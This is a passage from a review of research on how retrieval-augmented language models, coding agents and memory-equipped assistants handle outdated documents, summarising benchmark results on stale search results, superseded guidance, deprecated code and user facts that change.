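| Only the current one | 93.2% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3% | 23.3% |
| Neither | 52.4% | 11.6% | 35.9% |
| Only the outdated one | 24.7% | 2.6% | 72.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues call the third row a paradox because the model had identified the outdated answer yet gave more wrong answers than in the second row. However, the model also rejected the current answer in the third row, so its rejection of the outdated one is weak evidence that it knew which was outdated. Similarly, a model that labels every question ambiguous hasn't shown that it can recognise ambiguity.

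When the model told the two answers apart, it was rarely wrong. Most errors therefore probably happened because the model didn't notice the difference, rather than because it noticed and failed to act on it. But this evidence is only a correlation, and some questions may be easier both to judge and to answer.

### Why search finds both versions

A search program could prevent these errors by returning only the current page. Keyword search can't do this by itself, because it scores a page mainly by the words it shares with the question. The old article contains the sentence "The current Master of the Horse is Lord de Mauley", and the new one has the same sentence with a different name. The question contains neither name, so both sentences match it equally well, including on the word "current".

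Many systems instead convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which represent their meaning. The program then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". The old and new versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy because they cover the same subject.

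Better matching therefore tends to find more of both current and outdated passages. In *HoH*, a re-ranker (a second program that sorts the search results more carefully) raised the share of questions with the current passage in the top five from 73.1% to 77.5%, and the share with the outdated passage from 55.1% to 56.8%.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. Each question came with one right passage and 50 wrong ones, all with dates. Of the wrong passages that ranked above the right one, 84–98% were outdated, and the rest were current but didn't answer the question. These percentages depend partly on how many outdated passages each set contained. An and colleagues blame training and tests that reward a close match in meaning and rarely include facts that change.

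### Discounting old pages

A search engine can lower a page's score as it ages. Ouyang and colleagues used a Gaussian discount, which follows a bell curve. In a simple version,

new score = match with the question × exp(−age² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how fast the score falls. Before the discount, the top five results included the outdated page for 88% of questions and the current page for 87%. Afterwards the figures were 50% and 70%. The discount removed many outdated pages, but the current page was now missing from the top five for three questions in ten.

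If σ were three months, for example, the page naming Lord Ashton, which is four months old on 1 November, would keep 41% of its score. The page naming Lord de Mauley, which is five months old, would keep 25%, so the two would be in the right order. But a page about some other royal office, edited that day, would keep its whole score and rank above both if it matched the question half as well as they do. Pages stating a fact that changed long ago and has stayed the same since would lose the most.

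More elaborate methods have the same problem. On *HoH*, a system called MRAG cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five results from 55% to 6%, but it also cut the share with the current passage from 73% to 32%. Another system, TempRALM, cut these shares to 24% and 47%, respectively.

*FRESCO* reports more encouraging results. An and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, and keep the versions that worked best. They scored the rankings on questions about changing facts and on ordinary questions where the dates were random and irrelevant. A score of 100 means the right passages always came first.

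| Method | Changing facts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| One of the rewritten instructions | 77.7 | 61.0 |

The rewritten instruction scored 15 points higher on changing facts and no worse on ordinary questions, so the trade-off can be avoided, at least when every passage has a reliable date. MRAG also did much better on *FRESCO* than on *HoH*, perhaps because *FRESCO* always includes the right passage among the candidates.

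A system can also record which documents are versions of each other. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that *VersionRAG* (2025), which does this, reached 90% accuracy on questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. This method works well for software manuals and company policies, but it is harder to apply to news articles by different writers, which have no common version history.

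A question about last year may need last year's page rather than the newest version. *Q-TIE* (2026) uses the question to work out which period it concerns before sorting the results.

### Newer models

*HoH* has two main limits. Its outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same article, while outdated pages on the real web come from many sources and differ much more. The models it tested also date from 2024.

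Hu and colleagues tested newer models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Given only the right evidence, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly. Adding outdated web pages lowered this to 64.6%, or nine fewer correct answers. Qwen3.8-27B also lost about six points. In the *HoH* table above, one outdated passage lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 points, so the effect seems to have shrunk by about half. The comparison is rough, because the newer questions are harder and there are few of them. In a smaller test of 64 questions, the position of the right page made no significant difference.

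The same models did much worse when the wrong pages were misleading in other ways besides being old. Hu and colleagues added newer pages about a slightly different question, for instance about the United States instead of the world, and GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell to 55.6%. It fell to 43.1% when they also added invented claims and old pages with new publication dates, and to 34.0% when they hid the web addresses that made these pages look suspicious. Newer models may have become better at choosing the latest page, which leads to errors when that page is an old one republished with a new date.

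A single page can also have several dates. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an old and a new version of a Wikipedia page. Each version came with its edit date and a "collection date", the day a program had supposedly fetched the page. The collection date does not show which version is newer. But when the researchers swapped the two collection dates, so that the old version's matched the date in the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped.

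The strongest models were far less affected. On a smaller set of 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Step-by-step reasoning may partly explain this, since turning it on cut the loss for the open model Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 points to 11.1, but another reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 51.8.

Strong models still struggle with mixed results from live web search. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of Hu and colleagues' 144 questions correctly with its own search tool and 48.6% with no search. With poorer results from DuckDuckGo, it scored 36.1%, lower than with no search. Of its failures with its own search tool, 88.9% involved mishandling the evidence and 27.8% involved failing to find it (some involved both). The researchers also found errors in the benchmarks' answer keys, 76% of which were answers that had been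 correct when recorded but had since gone out of date.

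## A superseded document against a correct answer

Sometimes the only document in the context is outdated, and the model would have answered correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often such a document turns a right answer into a wrong one. *HoH* also tested outdated passages on their own, but mostly on questions that the models could not answer unaided. "Poisoning" is a term from computer security, where an attacker plants false text for a model to find. Stale-document poisoning involves no attacker, and every document was accurate until the guidance changed.

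### Counting lost answers

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose answer in official sources has changed. They cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and platform policy (70). One legal reversal concerns *Chevron*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled it in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The advice in a 2015 memo that a judge should defer to the agency was correct until that ruling and is now wrong.

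Each question comes with a current answer, a superseded answer and a short document supporting each. A model first answers without any document. The researchers keep the questions it gets right and ask them again with the outdated document in the context:

poisoning rate = correct answers lost after the outdated document / correct answers without a document

In symbols, if E is the set of questions the model answers correctly unaided,

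P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[answer with the outdated document ≠ current answer]

where the sum runs over the questions in E, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The measure leaves out questions on which the model's own knowledge is out of date, because a document can't replace a correct answer that the model never had. There are many such questions. GPT-4o answered all 33 questions about long-settled medical changes correctly, but only 76% of the 87 about recent changes.

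The measure also counts unclear replies as lost answers, so not every lost answer is a confident error. Where the researchers give a breakdown, most are. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lost 35 answers, and 32 of its new replies gave the superseded recommendation. GPT-4o graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of those about platform policy.

### The effect of one document

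In the mildest version of the test, the document had a neutral header with its year ("Retrieved documentation from 2015", for example), followed by the old recommendation. The prompt gave no instructions for using the document. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 19 of its 51 correct answers (37%) and Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 of 53 (30%).

Ahmed and colleagues then added an instruction to follow the document "if it conflicts with prior knowledge". Losses rose to 38 of 51 (75%) for Qwen and 35 of 53 (66%) for Llama. In each model, the instruction led to 19 more losses and prevented none of the earlier ones. Labelling the document "most current" had a less consistent effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's loss rate to 61% but Llama's only to 34%, and it made no detectable difference when the instruction was present.

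The next table gives the results for all four domains, with both the instruction and the "most current" label.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
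| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |

Larger models were not consistently safer. In medicine both large models lost a bigger share of their correct answers than the small ones did.

The same instruction worked well when the document was current. On the 87 medical questions, no model lost a correct answer, and the current document corrected 97–100% of the answers that had been wrong without it. The comparison covered only medicine.

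GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). It lost far fewer in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are tiny. Ahmed and colleagues don't say which instruction GPT-5.5 received. If it was told to follow the document, 89% is in line with the large open models, but the result would be far more worrying if the header was neutral.

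### When retrieval does more harm than good

The medical results allow a rough estimate of how many outdated documents a collection can contain before a model would do better without it. Let U be the model's accuracy with no document, C its accuracy with a current one and O its accuracy with an outdated one. If a share s of the retrieved documents is outdated, accuracy with retrieval is

C − s × (C − O)

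which falls below U once s exceeds (C − U) / (C − O). The table below applies this to three models. It assumes that an outdated document never corrects an answer that was wrong before. For GPT-5.5 it also assumes that the model took all 87 questions and would get every one right from a current document.

| Model | No document | Current document | Outdated document | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
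| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 99% | 14% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 100% | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The weakest model gains from retrieval even when nearly half the documents are outdated, because it gets so many questions wrong without it. GPT-5.5 has little to gain, so one outdated document in 20 cancels the benefit. These thresholds hold only for questions whose answers have changed. On all other questions an old document is as good as a new one, so a real collection could contain many more old documents before retrieval did more harm than good.

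### Obedience, thin documents and small samples

When a model follows a document because it was instructed to, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction. The 75% and 66%, and the whole table of domains, are fairly open to this objection because they measure obedience at least as much as judgement. The objection applies less to the neutral header. With that header, Qwen2.5-7B lost between 29% and 44% of its correct answers in law, software and platform policy, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 15% and 17%. Even a neutral prompt hints at what the user wants, because people rarely put a document in front of a question unless they mean it to be used. However, the follow instruction allowed two or three sentences, enough to add that the guidance may have changed.

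Each document is also just one line built from a template, with a year and a recommendation, whereas a real clinical guideline runs to many pages. The extra pages might make the old advice more persuasive, or they might contain clues to its age, such as the name of a drug no longer on sale. The test can't show which effect is larger. The 97–100% result for current documents is also less impressive because the answer is almost all each document contains.

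With only 51 and 53 questions, the 95% ranges for the neutral header are about 25–51% for Qwen and 20–44% for Llama, so the two models may not differ. The effect of the instruction is much more certain, because both conditions used the same questions and all 19 changes in each model went in the same direction.

The study also doesn't compare outdated documents with ones that were never correct, so it is hard to tell whether outdated guidance misleads models more than any other plausible but false text would.

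### Context against stored knowledge

Other researchers have tested false documents directly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of "knowledge conflict": between the context and what a model learned in training, between two parts of the context, and within the model's stored knowledge. Stale-document poisoning is an example of the first kind, and the mixed search results in *HoH* are an example of the second.

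*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early large test of how models respond when a document contradicts their own answer. It has 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, each with a document that contains the answer. The researchers altered the answer in the document by varying amounts and compared each model's replies with and without the document. When the model was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. When the document was right and the model wrong, both switched about 90% of the time.

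Models also give up correct answers for facts that were never true, and GPT-4o's rate was higher than the neutral rates for outdated guidance. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing in them suggests that being outdated makes a document especially misleading. Models may still be more likely to accept superseded guidance than most errors, because experts once recommended it and it is rarely absurd. Wu and colleagues found that models were less likely to accept an altered fact the further it was from the truth. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o repeated a document's figure of 45 mg but ignored one of 300 mg.

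Models were also less likely to switch when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this pattern in a simple fix that generates one answer with the document and one without. It ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers generated the same way, then keeps the answer that ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept its own wrong answer despite a correct document more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%. That would be a poor trade for questions about recent changes, where the model's own answer is often outdated.

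The wording of the prompt also affected how much GPT-4 relied on the document. It relied on it less when a "loose" prompt asked it to use its own reasonable judgement than when a "strict" one told it to use only the context. The standard prompt, which Wu and colleagues based on popular software for building RAG systems, tells the model to use the retrieved context to answer. Many real systems may therefore use prompts that fall between the neutral header and the instruction to follow the document.

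The problem has persisted since 2024. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) put common misconceptions into the context as a worst case, and ordinary RAG answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. Their alternative has the model write down its own answer and the document's answer separately, identify where they disagree and then decide. On documents in which one name had replaced another, this method scored 88.0%, compared with 79.3% for a prompt that only warned about conflicts.

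Augenstein (2026) describes the opposite failure in the keynote abstract *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, noting that models often ignore context that contradicts their training. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues that found a strong preference for training data, and a 2023 study in which the result depended on how the context was framed. Models probably have no fixed preference for one source over the other. A system that relied less on documents would replace fewer correct answers with outdated guidance, but it would also miss more of the updates that RAG is meant to supply.

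### Publication date and validity period

To trust the right documents, a model has to work out whether each one still applies. That depends on the document's validity period, the time during which its content holds, rather than its publication date. The 2015 memo about *Chevron* states a rule that was valid from 1984 to 2024, so the memo is out of date. A 1990 ruling that no court has overturned still applies, even though it is older than the memo.

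Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can get from one to the other. They took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old guidance ended, and gave a model the same document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On the earlier date the document still applied, and on the later one it didn't. The model chose between the old and the current answer, so it should have picked the old one first and the current one second. The "applicability gap" measures how well it managed:

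gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

A model that ignores the dates has a gap of zero, and a perfect one has a gap of 100 points. Two further versions of the prompt also included the date the guidance stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
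|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 7. With an end date, Qwen switched correctly on all 50 in both the sentence and table versions, and Llama on 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved much less, so adding an end date does not solve the problem for them.

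The low scores for dates alone reflect missing knowledge as well as a failure to apply it, so the result is less bad than it looks. A document from 2015 and a question from 2025 don't show whether anything changed in between, so the model must already know about the change. Every model received all 50 questions whether or not it had that knowledge, and some of the reversals may have happened after its training data ended. Paying closer attention to dates would not help with those.

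The stated end date removes that need, so the model only has to compare two dates. The nearly perfect scores show that large models can do this and act on the result. But whoever wrote the 2015 memo couldn't have put "valid until 2024" on it, so somebody has to go back and mark old documents when the rules change.

In a separate test, two small models labeled the medical documents as current, superseded or uncertain, given the dates. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the 87 outdated documents uncertain and only one superseded. Llama-3.1-8B called all 87 superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a different prompt included the outdated document and told Llama to follow the document, Llama no longer correctly answered 35 of 53 questions that it could answer unaided. A model's own warning label may therefore do little good if the prompt tells the model to follow the document.

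### Swapping a date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also looked at how the question's date affects the answer inside the two large models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in successive steps called layers. The researchers ran two prompts that differed only in the question's date, so that the document was valid in one and expired in the other. When they copied the numbers at that date's position from the valid run into the expired run, the model's preference moved back towards the old answer. Copying the numbers at the position of the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

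This result mainly confirms that the method works. The swap took place at the first layer, where the numbers contain little more than the date itself, so it was almost the same as retyping the date. In Llama-3.1-70B, the swap shifted the score for the old answer by 7.82 units, and changing the date in the text shifted it by 7.78.

Tracing the date's influence through the later layers was more informative. By layer 39 of Llama-3.1-70B, three-quarters of the effect had reached the point in the text where the model produces its answer. Much of it arrived through a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one place in the text to another. The same heads were active when the model compared two ordinary dates or checked whether a number was above a limit. This suggests that models use general comparison mechanisms to decide whether a document applies, rather than a special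 part for expired information.

The experiment doesn't explain why models fail when they have only dates. It used up to 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already preferred the right answer on both dates. The model also chose between two options, so the same heads may not matter when it writes freely. Adjusting the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B to repair poisoned answers fixed at most 2 of 14 medical answers, no better than random adjustments.

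### Deprecated code

Software had the lowest poisoning rate for three of the four open models. This is possibly because popular functions appear so often in training text that an outdated document is less likely to override what the model learned about the current version, as *ClashEval* would predict, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this. Their software questions are also more like an exam than everyday programming. A code assistant usually works from the surrounding program, which may be years old and whose outdated parts are seldom marked.

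Programmers rely on libraries, packages of ready-made functions that change with each release. Before maintainers remove a function, they mark it as deprecated, which means it still works but will disappear later. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced torch.gels with torch.lstsq in 2019, then replaced torch.lstsq with torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021.

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 28,125 functions from public code. Each function was cut off just before a line containing either a deprecated call or its replacement, so the model couldn't copy the call. When a model suggested one of the two calls, it chose the deprecated one 70–90% of the time after outdated code, where the original function had used that call, and 9–18% of the time after current code.

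Variable names and neighbouring calls were apparently enough to make the old call the likely continuation, even though no sentence in these prompts recommended it. But the percentages cover only the 9–23% of cases in which the models suggested either the old call or its replacement. The models may also have seen some of the public functions in training and remembered the code that followed. They are now several generations old, and a deprecated call isn't yet an error, since it runs until a later release removes it.

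A newer experiment isolates the effect of age better. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took from five Python projects 17 helper functions whose inputs had changed between versions. A model had to write code that called the helper, and the prompt contained the old definition, the new one, both or neither, with no label showing which was current.

Given only the old definition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used the obsolete form in 15 of 17 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. Given no definition, neither model used the obsolete form, but only 1 of the 17 completions was right. Adding the current definition to the old one prevented most of the errors, and the order of the two made no overall difference.

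These rates are far above the 17–35% for software in the poisoning study, probably because the models had no knowledge of their own that contradicted the old definition. They knew the answers to the poisoning questions but could hardly ever guess how a particular project's helper function worked. Weng and colleagues call their result an upper bound because they told the models to use the retrieved code and hid every clue to its age. The sample of seventeen functions is also too small to give a precise rate.

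Coding agents edit files and run commands by themselves, so they have a chance to discover that a document is wrong. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied the files that tell such agents how to work on a project. They cite a survey that found possibly outdated references in 23% of 356 projects' instruction files. For their own experiment, they chose three real outdated lines and had two models fix 22 small bugs with each line left unchanged, corrected or deleted, in 732 runs in total.

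One line in the instruction file gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. Another line gave an old location for some code, but no agent went there because no task required it. The agents fixed the bugs in nearly every run regardless of the instruction file. With the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more steps per run than with the correct one, an increase of a third.

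The agents recovered because the project contradicted the instruction, although the contradiction was easy to miss. The outdated command ran no tests, but the agents had passed its output through a second program, so the computer reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would read the same outdated command. A doctor or lawyer who receives superseded advice gets no error message to show that it is out of date.

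Code assistants can also ignore an update they have been given. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a description of each of 270 recent library changes and asked for a working example. The models used the change in about 75% of cases, and only 42.55% of those examples ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Ashik and colleagues attribute the failures to outdated patterns learned in training, but their figures suggest a mixture of causes. Only 16.4% of the failures to use a change involved the old function, and 97 of the 270 changes were new functions with no old version to fall back on.

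Version numbers are as weak a cue as dates. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on completing calls for particular versions of three Python libraries. Stating the version did not measurably improve accuracy, but adding the right documentation raised it by 10–20 points. A version number is of little use to a model that has not learned how the versions differ. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped, but the researchers switched it off.

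A plain list of old names and their replacements can fix most deprecated calls. Wang and colleagues had a program watch for deprecated calls, swap in the replacement and let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of them in every open model they tested. Adding a note about the replacement to the prompt worked less well. Like an end date on a document, the list shows what is no longer current, and library maintainers already publish most of it in their release notes.

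### Ranking documents by date

Medicine and law have no such list, so Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep outdated documents out of the context by changing how the search program ranks them. Their re-ranker takes the four documents that best match the question and scores each one as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement notice

Similarity is the embedding score described in the previous section. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The last term is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one rule superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

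Suppose a collection runs from 2004 to 2024. An outdated document from 2014 has a similarity of 0.80, and the current one, from 2024, has 0.70. The outdated document scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the current one scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85, so the current one ranks first. If someone has swapped the two dates, the outdated document scores 0.90 and the current one 0.60. A replacement notice would raise the current one only to 0.70, so the outdated document would still rank first.

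Each question in the test had one current document and two outdated ones. The figures below are the percentages of poisoned answers, first with ordinary search and then with the re-ranker.

| Domain and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 54.0 | 67.0 → 66.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 71.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 → 56.3 | 59.8 → 57.5 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1 → 52.9 | 49.4 → 50.6 |

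With correct dates, the re-ranker cut the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, it made little difference. Even with correct dates, more than half the answers were still poisoned in every case. The percentages seem to cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including those the models get wrong unaided, so they aren't comparable with the earlier poisoning rates.

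With wrong dates, the formula never selected the current document in any of the four domains, which is worse than ordinary search. This is a serious weakness for collections that record the date someone uploaded or reformatted a file. Even with correct dates, the formula has the same flaw as the age discounts tried on *HoH*, because it lowers the score of an old ruling that still stands.

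## Outdated facts in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes about their users, so that a user who mentioned a nut allergy in March doesn't have to mention it again in June. These notes go out of date like any other document, but nobody publishes a change in a user's life as they would when a court overrules a decision or a hospital changes a dose. The user may never mention the change directly.

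An assistant's memory is usually a small retrieval system. After a conversation, a program saves dated notes, which are either the messages themselves or short statements that a language model extracts from them ("cycles to work every day"). When the user asks a new question, the program retrieves the notes most similar to it, often by comparing embeddings. Some programs also compare each new note with similar old ones, and may update or delete the old ones. A model with a large enough context can instead receive all the earlier conversations in full.

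### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys biking to work every day and asks for gear advice. Months later, the same user writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday," and asks how to recover. If the user then asks for a commute plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest the bike. But the message about the leg doesn't mention cycling, and a search for notes about commuting will probably find the one about the bike first.

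Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. It has two conditions:

new message + common knowledge ⇒ the old belief is false

no message since the old one states this outright

The message "I no longer cycle" would break the second condition. The researchers distinguish two types of conflict. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern the same fact about the user, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines another, as when the broken leg undermines the fact that the user cycles.

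The benchmark has 400 scenarios, 200 of each type, with three questions per scenario, for a total of 1,200 questions. In an example from the researchers' instructions for writing the questions, a user praises a daily bike ride to the office and later complains about having to wear a leg cast for at least six more weeks.

| Test | Question | A reply passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Does the user still commute by bike? | recognises that this may no longer be true |
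| Rejecting a false premise | Since the user enjoys the daily ride, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow? | objects, or takes the injury into account |
| Acting on the new state | I have a meeting at the office tomorrow. What is the best way to get there? | suggests something possible with a leg in a cast |

Language models wrote the scenarios, and members of the research team reviewed and edited them. A program then placed the two messages among 50 conversations, most of them on unrelated subjects, that totaled about 150,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the replies, and its grades matched human ones on 95.8% of a sample of 240.

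### Noticing, objecting and acting

The plain models in the table received the conversations themselves, while LightMem is a program that stores and retrieves notes. The first percentage in each pair is for same-attribute conflicts, and the second is for propagated conflicts.

| System | Noticing | Rejecting the premise | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
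| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best plain model by a wide margin. On same-attribute conflicts, it detected 92% of the changes when asked about them directly, but flagged the outdated premise in only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact. Models show a similar gap with ambiguous questions, which they often label correctly but answer anyway. The wording of the questions seems to cause much of Gemini's gap, since it did far better on the acting test, where the question contains no false premise.

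The false-premise test is slightly unfair to the models. Its question comes after the update and includes a present-tense statement that the user rides every day. A model could take that statement as a newer update, particularly for a change that people sometimes reverse, such as a move to another city. Even so, a good reply would mention the discrepancy, and any reply that acknowledges the updated fact passes the test.

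Some of the failures aren't confident errors. On the noticing test, a reply of "I don't know" fails, as does a confident reply that the user still cycles. A vague plan also fails the acting test, where the grader was a little strict. It rejected 7 of the 42 replies in the checked sample that people had accepted.

### Retrieved but not used

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory programs, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem scored higher than GPT-4o-mini did with the conversations alone. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%.

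On the false-premise questions, the 20 notes LightMem retrieved included the update in 77.5% of cases, but 99% of the answers in those cases still failed. The old note ranked first in 84.5% of the searches and the new one in 7.5%, as expected of similarity search when the question repeats the old fact. The acting questions mention neither fact, and the old note ranked first for only 25.5% of them. Even so, when the retrieved notes included the update, 78.6% of the answers to these questions failed.

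In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly said so when asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, but it gave Seattle advice when asked for neighbourhood resources there. In the search for that second request, the old note about Seattle ranked first and the best note about Austin ranked tenth.

The 99% is weaker evidence against LightMem than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini failed every false-premise question even when it had the conversations themselves. A better memory program might not have helped it much. The figures from the storage stage are more informative about LightMem. When the new information arrived, the three closest existing notes included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for updating. The others stayed in the store unmarked, alongside the notes that contradicted them.

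Chao and colleagues also measured attention inside two plain Qwen models, meaning how strongly the computation at one point in the text draws on another. When processing the question, the models drew on both the old and the new conversation, but when processing the new conversation, they drew only weakly on the old one, so they may have done little to reconcile the two before the question arrived. On the acting test, correct answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the newer conversation. This is a correlation from groups of at most 20 cases, so it doesn't establish the cause of the errors.

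### Whether a scorpion implies a move

All these scores depend on the assumption that the new message cancels the old one, which is doubtful in some of the scenarios. In one, a user who has got used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot and blames the hot, dry weather for driving it inside. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. In another, a user who once insulated windows against coastal damp later describes sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering system for desert plants. That is better evidence of a move, though the user could be looking after someone else's house.

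Such puzzles come partly from the method. Chao and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to write propagated conflicts as an award-winning mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues in casual dialogue. The reviewers were supposed to reject loose associations, but they saw the intended explanation when judging each pair of messages, which can make an inference look more obvious than it is. Chao and colleagues report no test of whether people who hadn't seen the explanation would reach the same conclusion.

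The scoring makes up for some of this. A reply passes the noticing test if it recognises that the old fact might no longer hold, so the model doesn't have to declare that the user has left Portland. The acting test is stricter because the plan has to fit the new state. Asking "Are you still in Portland?" might well fail this test, even though it would be the best reply if the user followed the scorpion message with a request for restaurant tips.

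Another weakness is that every scenario contains a conflict, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many valid notes a system would wrongly discard. A program that doubted every old note would do very well at noticing changes and rejecting premises, even though it would also keep asking people who hadn't moved in ten years whether their address had changed.

### An old note and a current record

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) used simpler conflicts with no inference to dispute. They tested four small Qwen3 models on 300 short scenarios, each with three possible answers. In half the scenarios, the stored note is the only relevant information, as when a user asks the assistant to book their usual airline and the note names an airline they have since stopped using. In the other half, the context also contains a current record. A calendar entry might put a meeting in Room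 B, for example, while an old note gives Room A. The researchers measured

reliance = share of answers that follow the old note

effect of memory = accuracy with the note − accuracy without it

The table gives reliance in three situations.

| Model size (parameters) | Old note only | Plain old note and current record | Old note made to look newer than the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 92% | 19% | 63% |
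| 1.7 billion | 99% | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Hu and Ramachandran describe the first column as over-trust, but following the only information available isn't clearly an error. Nothing in the context indicates that the airline has changed, and a human assistant with the same note would probably book the same flight. The measured harm is also an artefact of the three options, which didn't include asking whether the airline was still United. Without a note, the models guessed and were right 35–37% of the time. With an outdated note, they were almost always wrong, so memory lowered accuracy by 33–37 points, which amounts to the loss of some lucky guesses.

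The second and third columns are more informative. The three larger models ignored a plain, outdated note when a current record was present. When the researchers made the same note look newer than the record, the largest model followed it every time. In a separate test that varied only the dates, the models' reliance on the note jumped when it was dated one day later than the record, then levelled off with later dates. The larger models were better at reading the dates, which seems to have made them easier to mislead.

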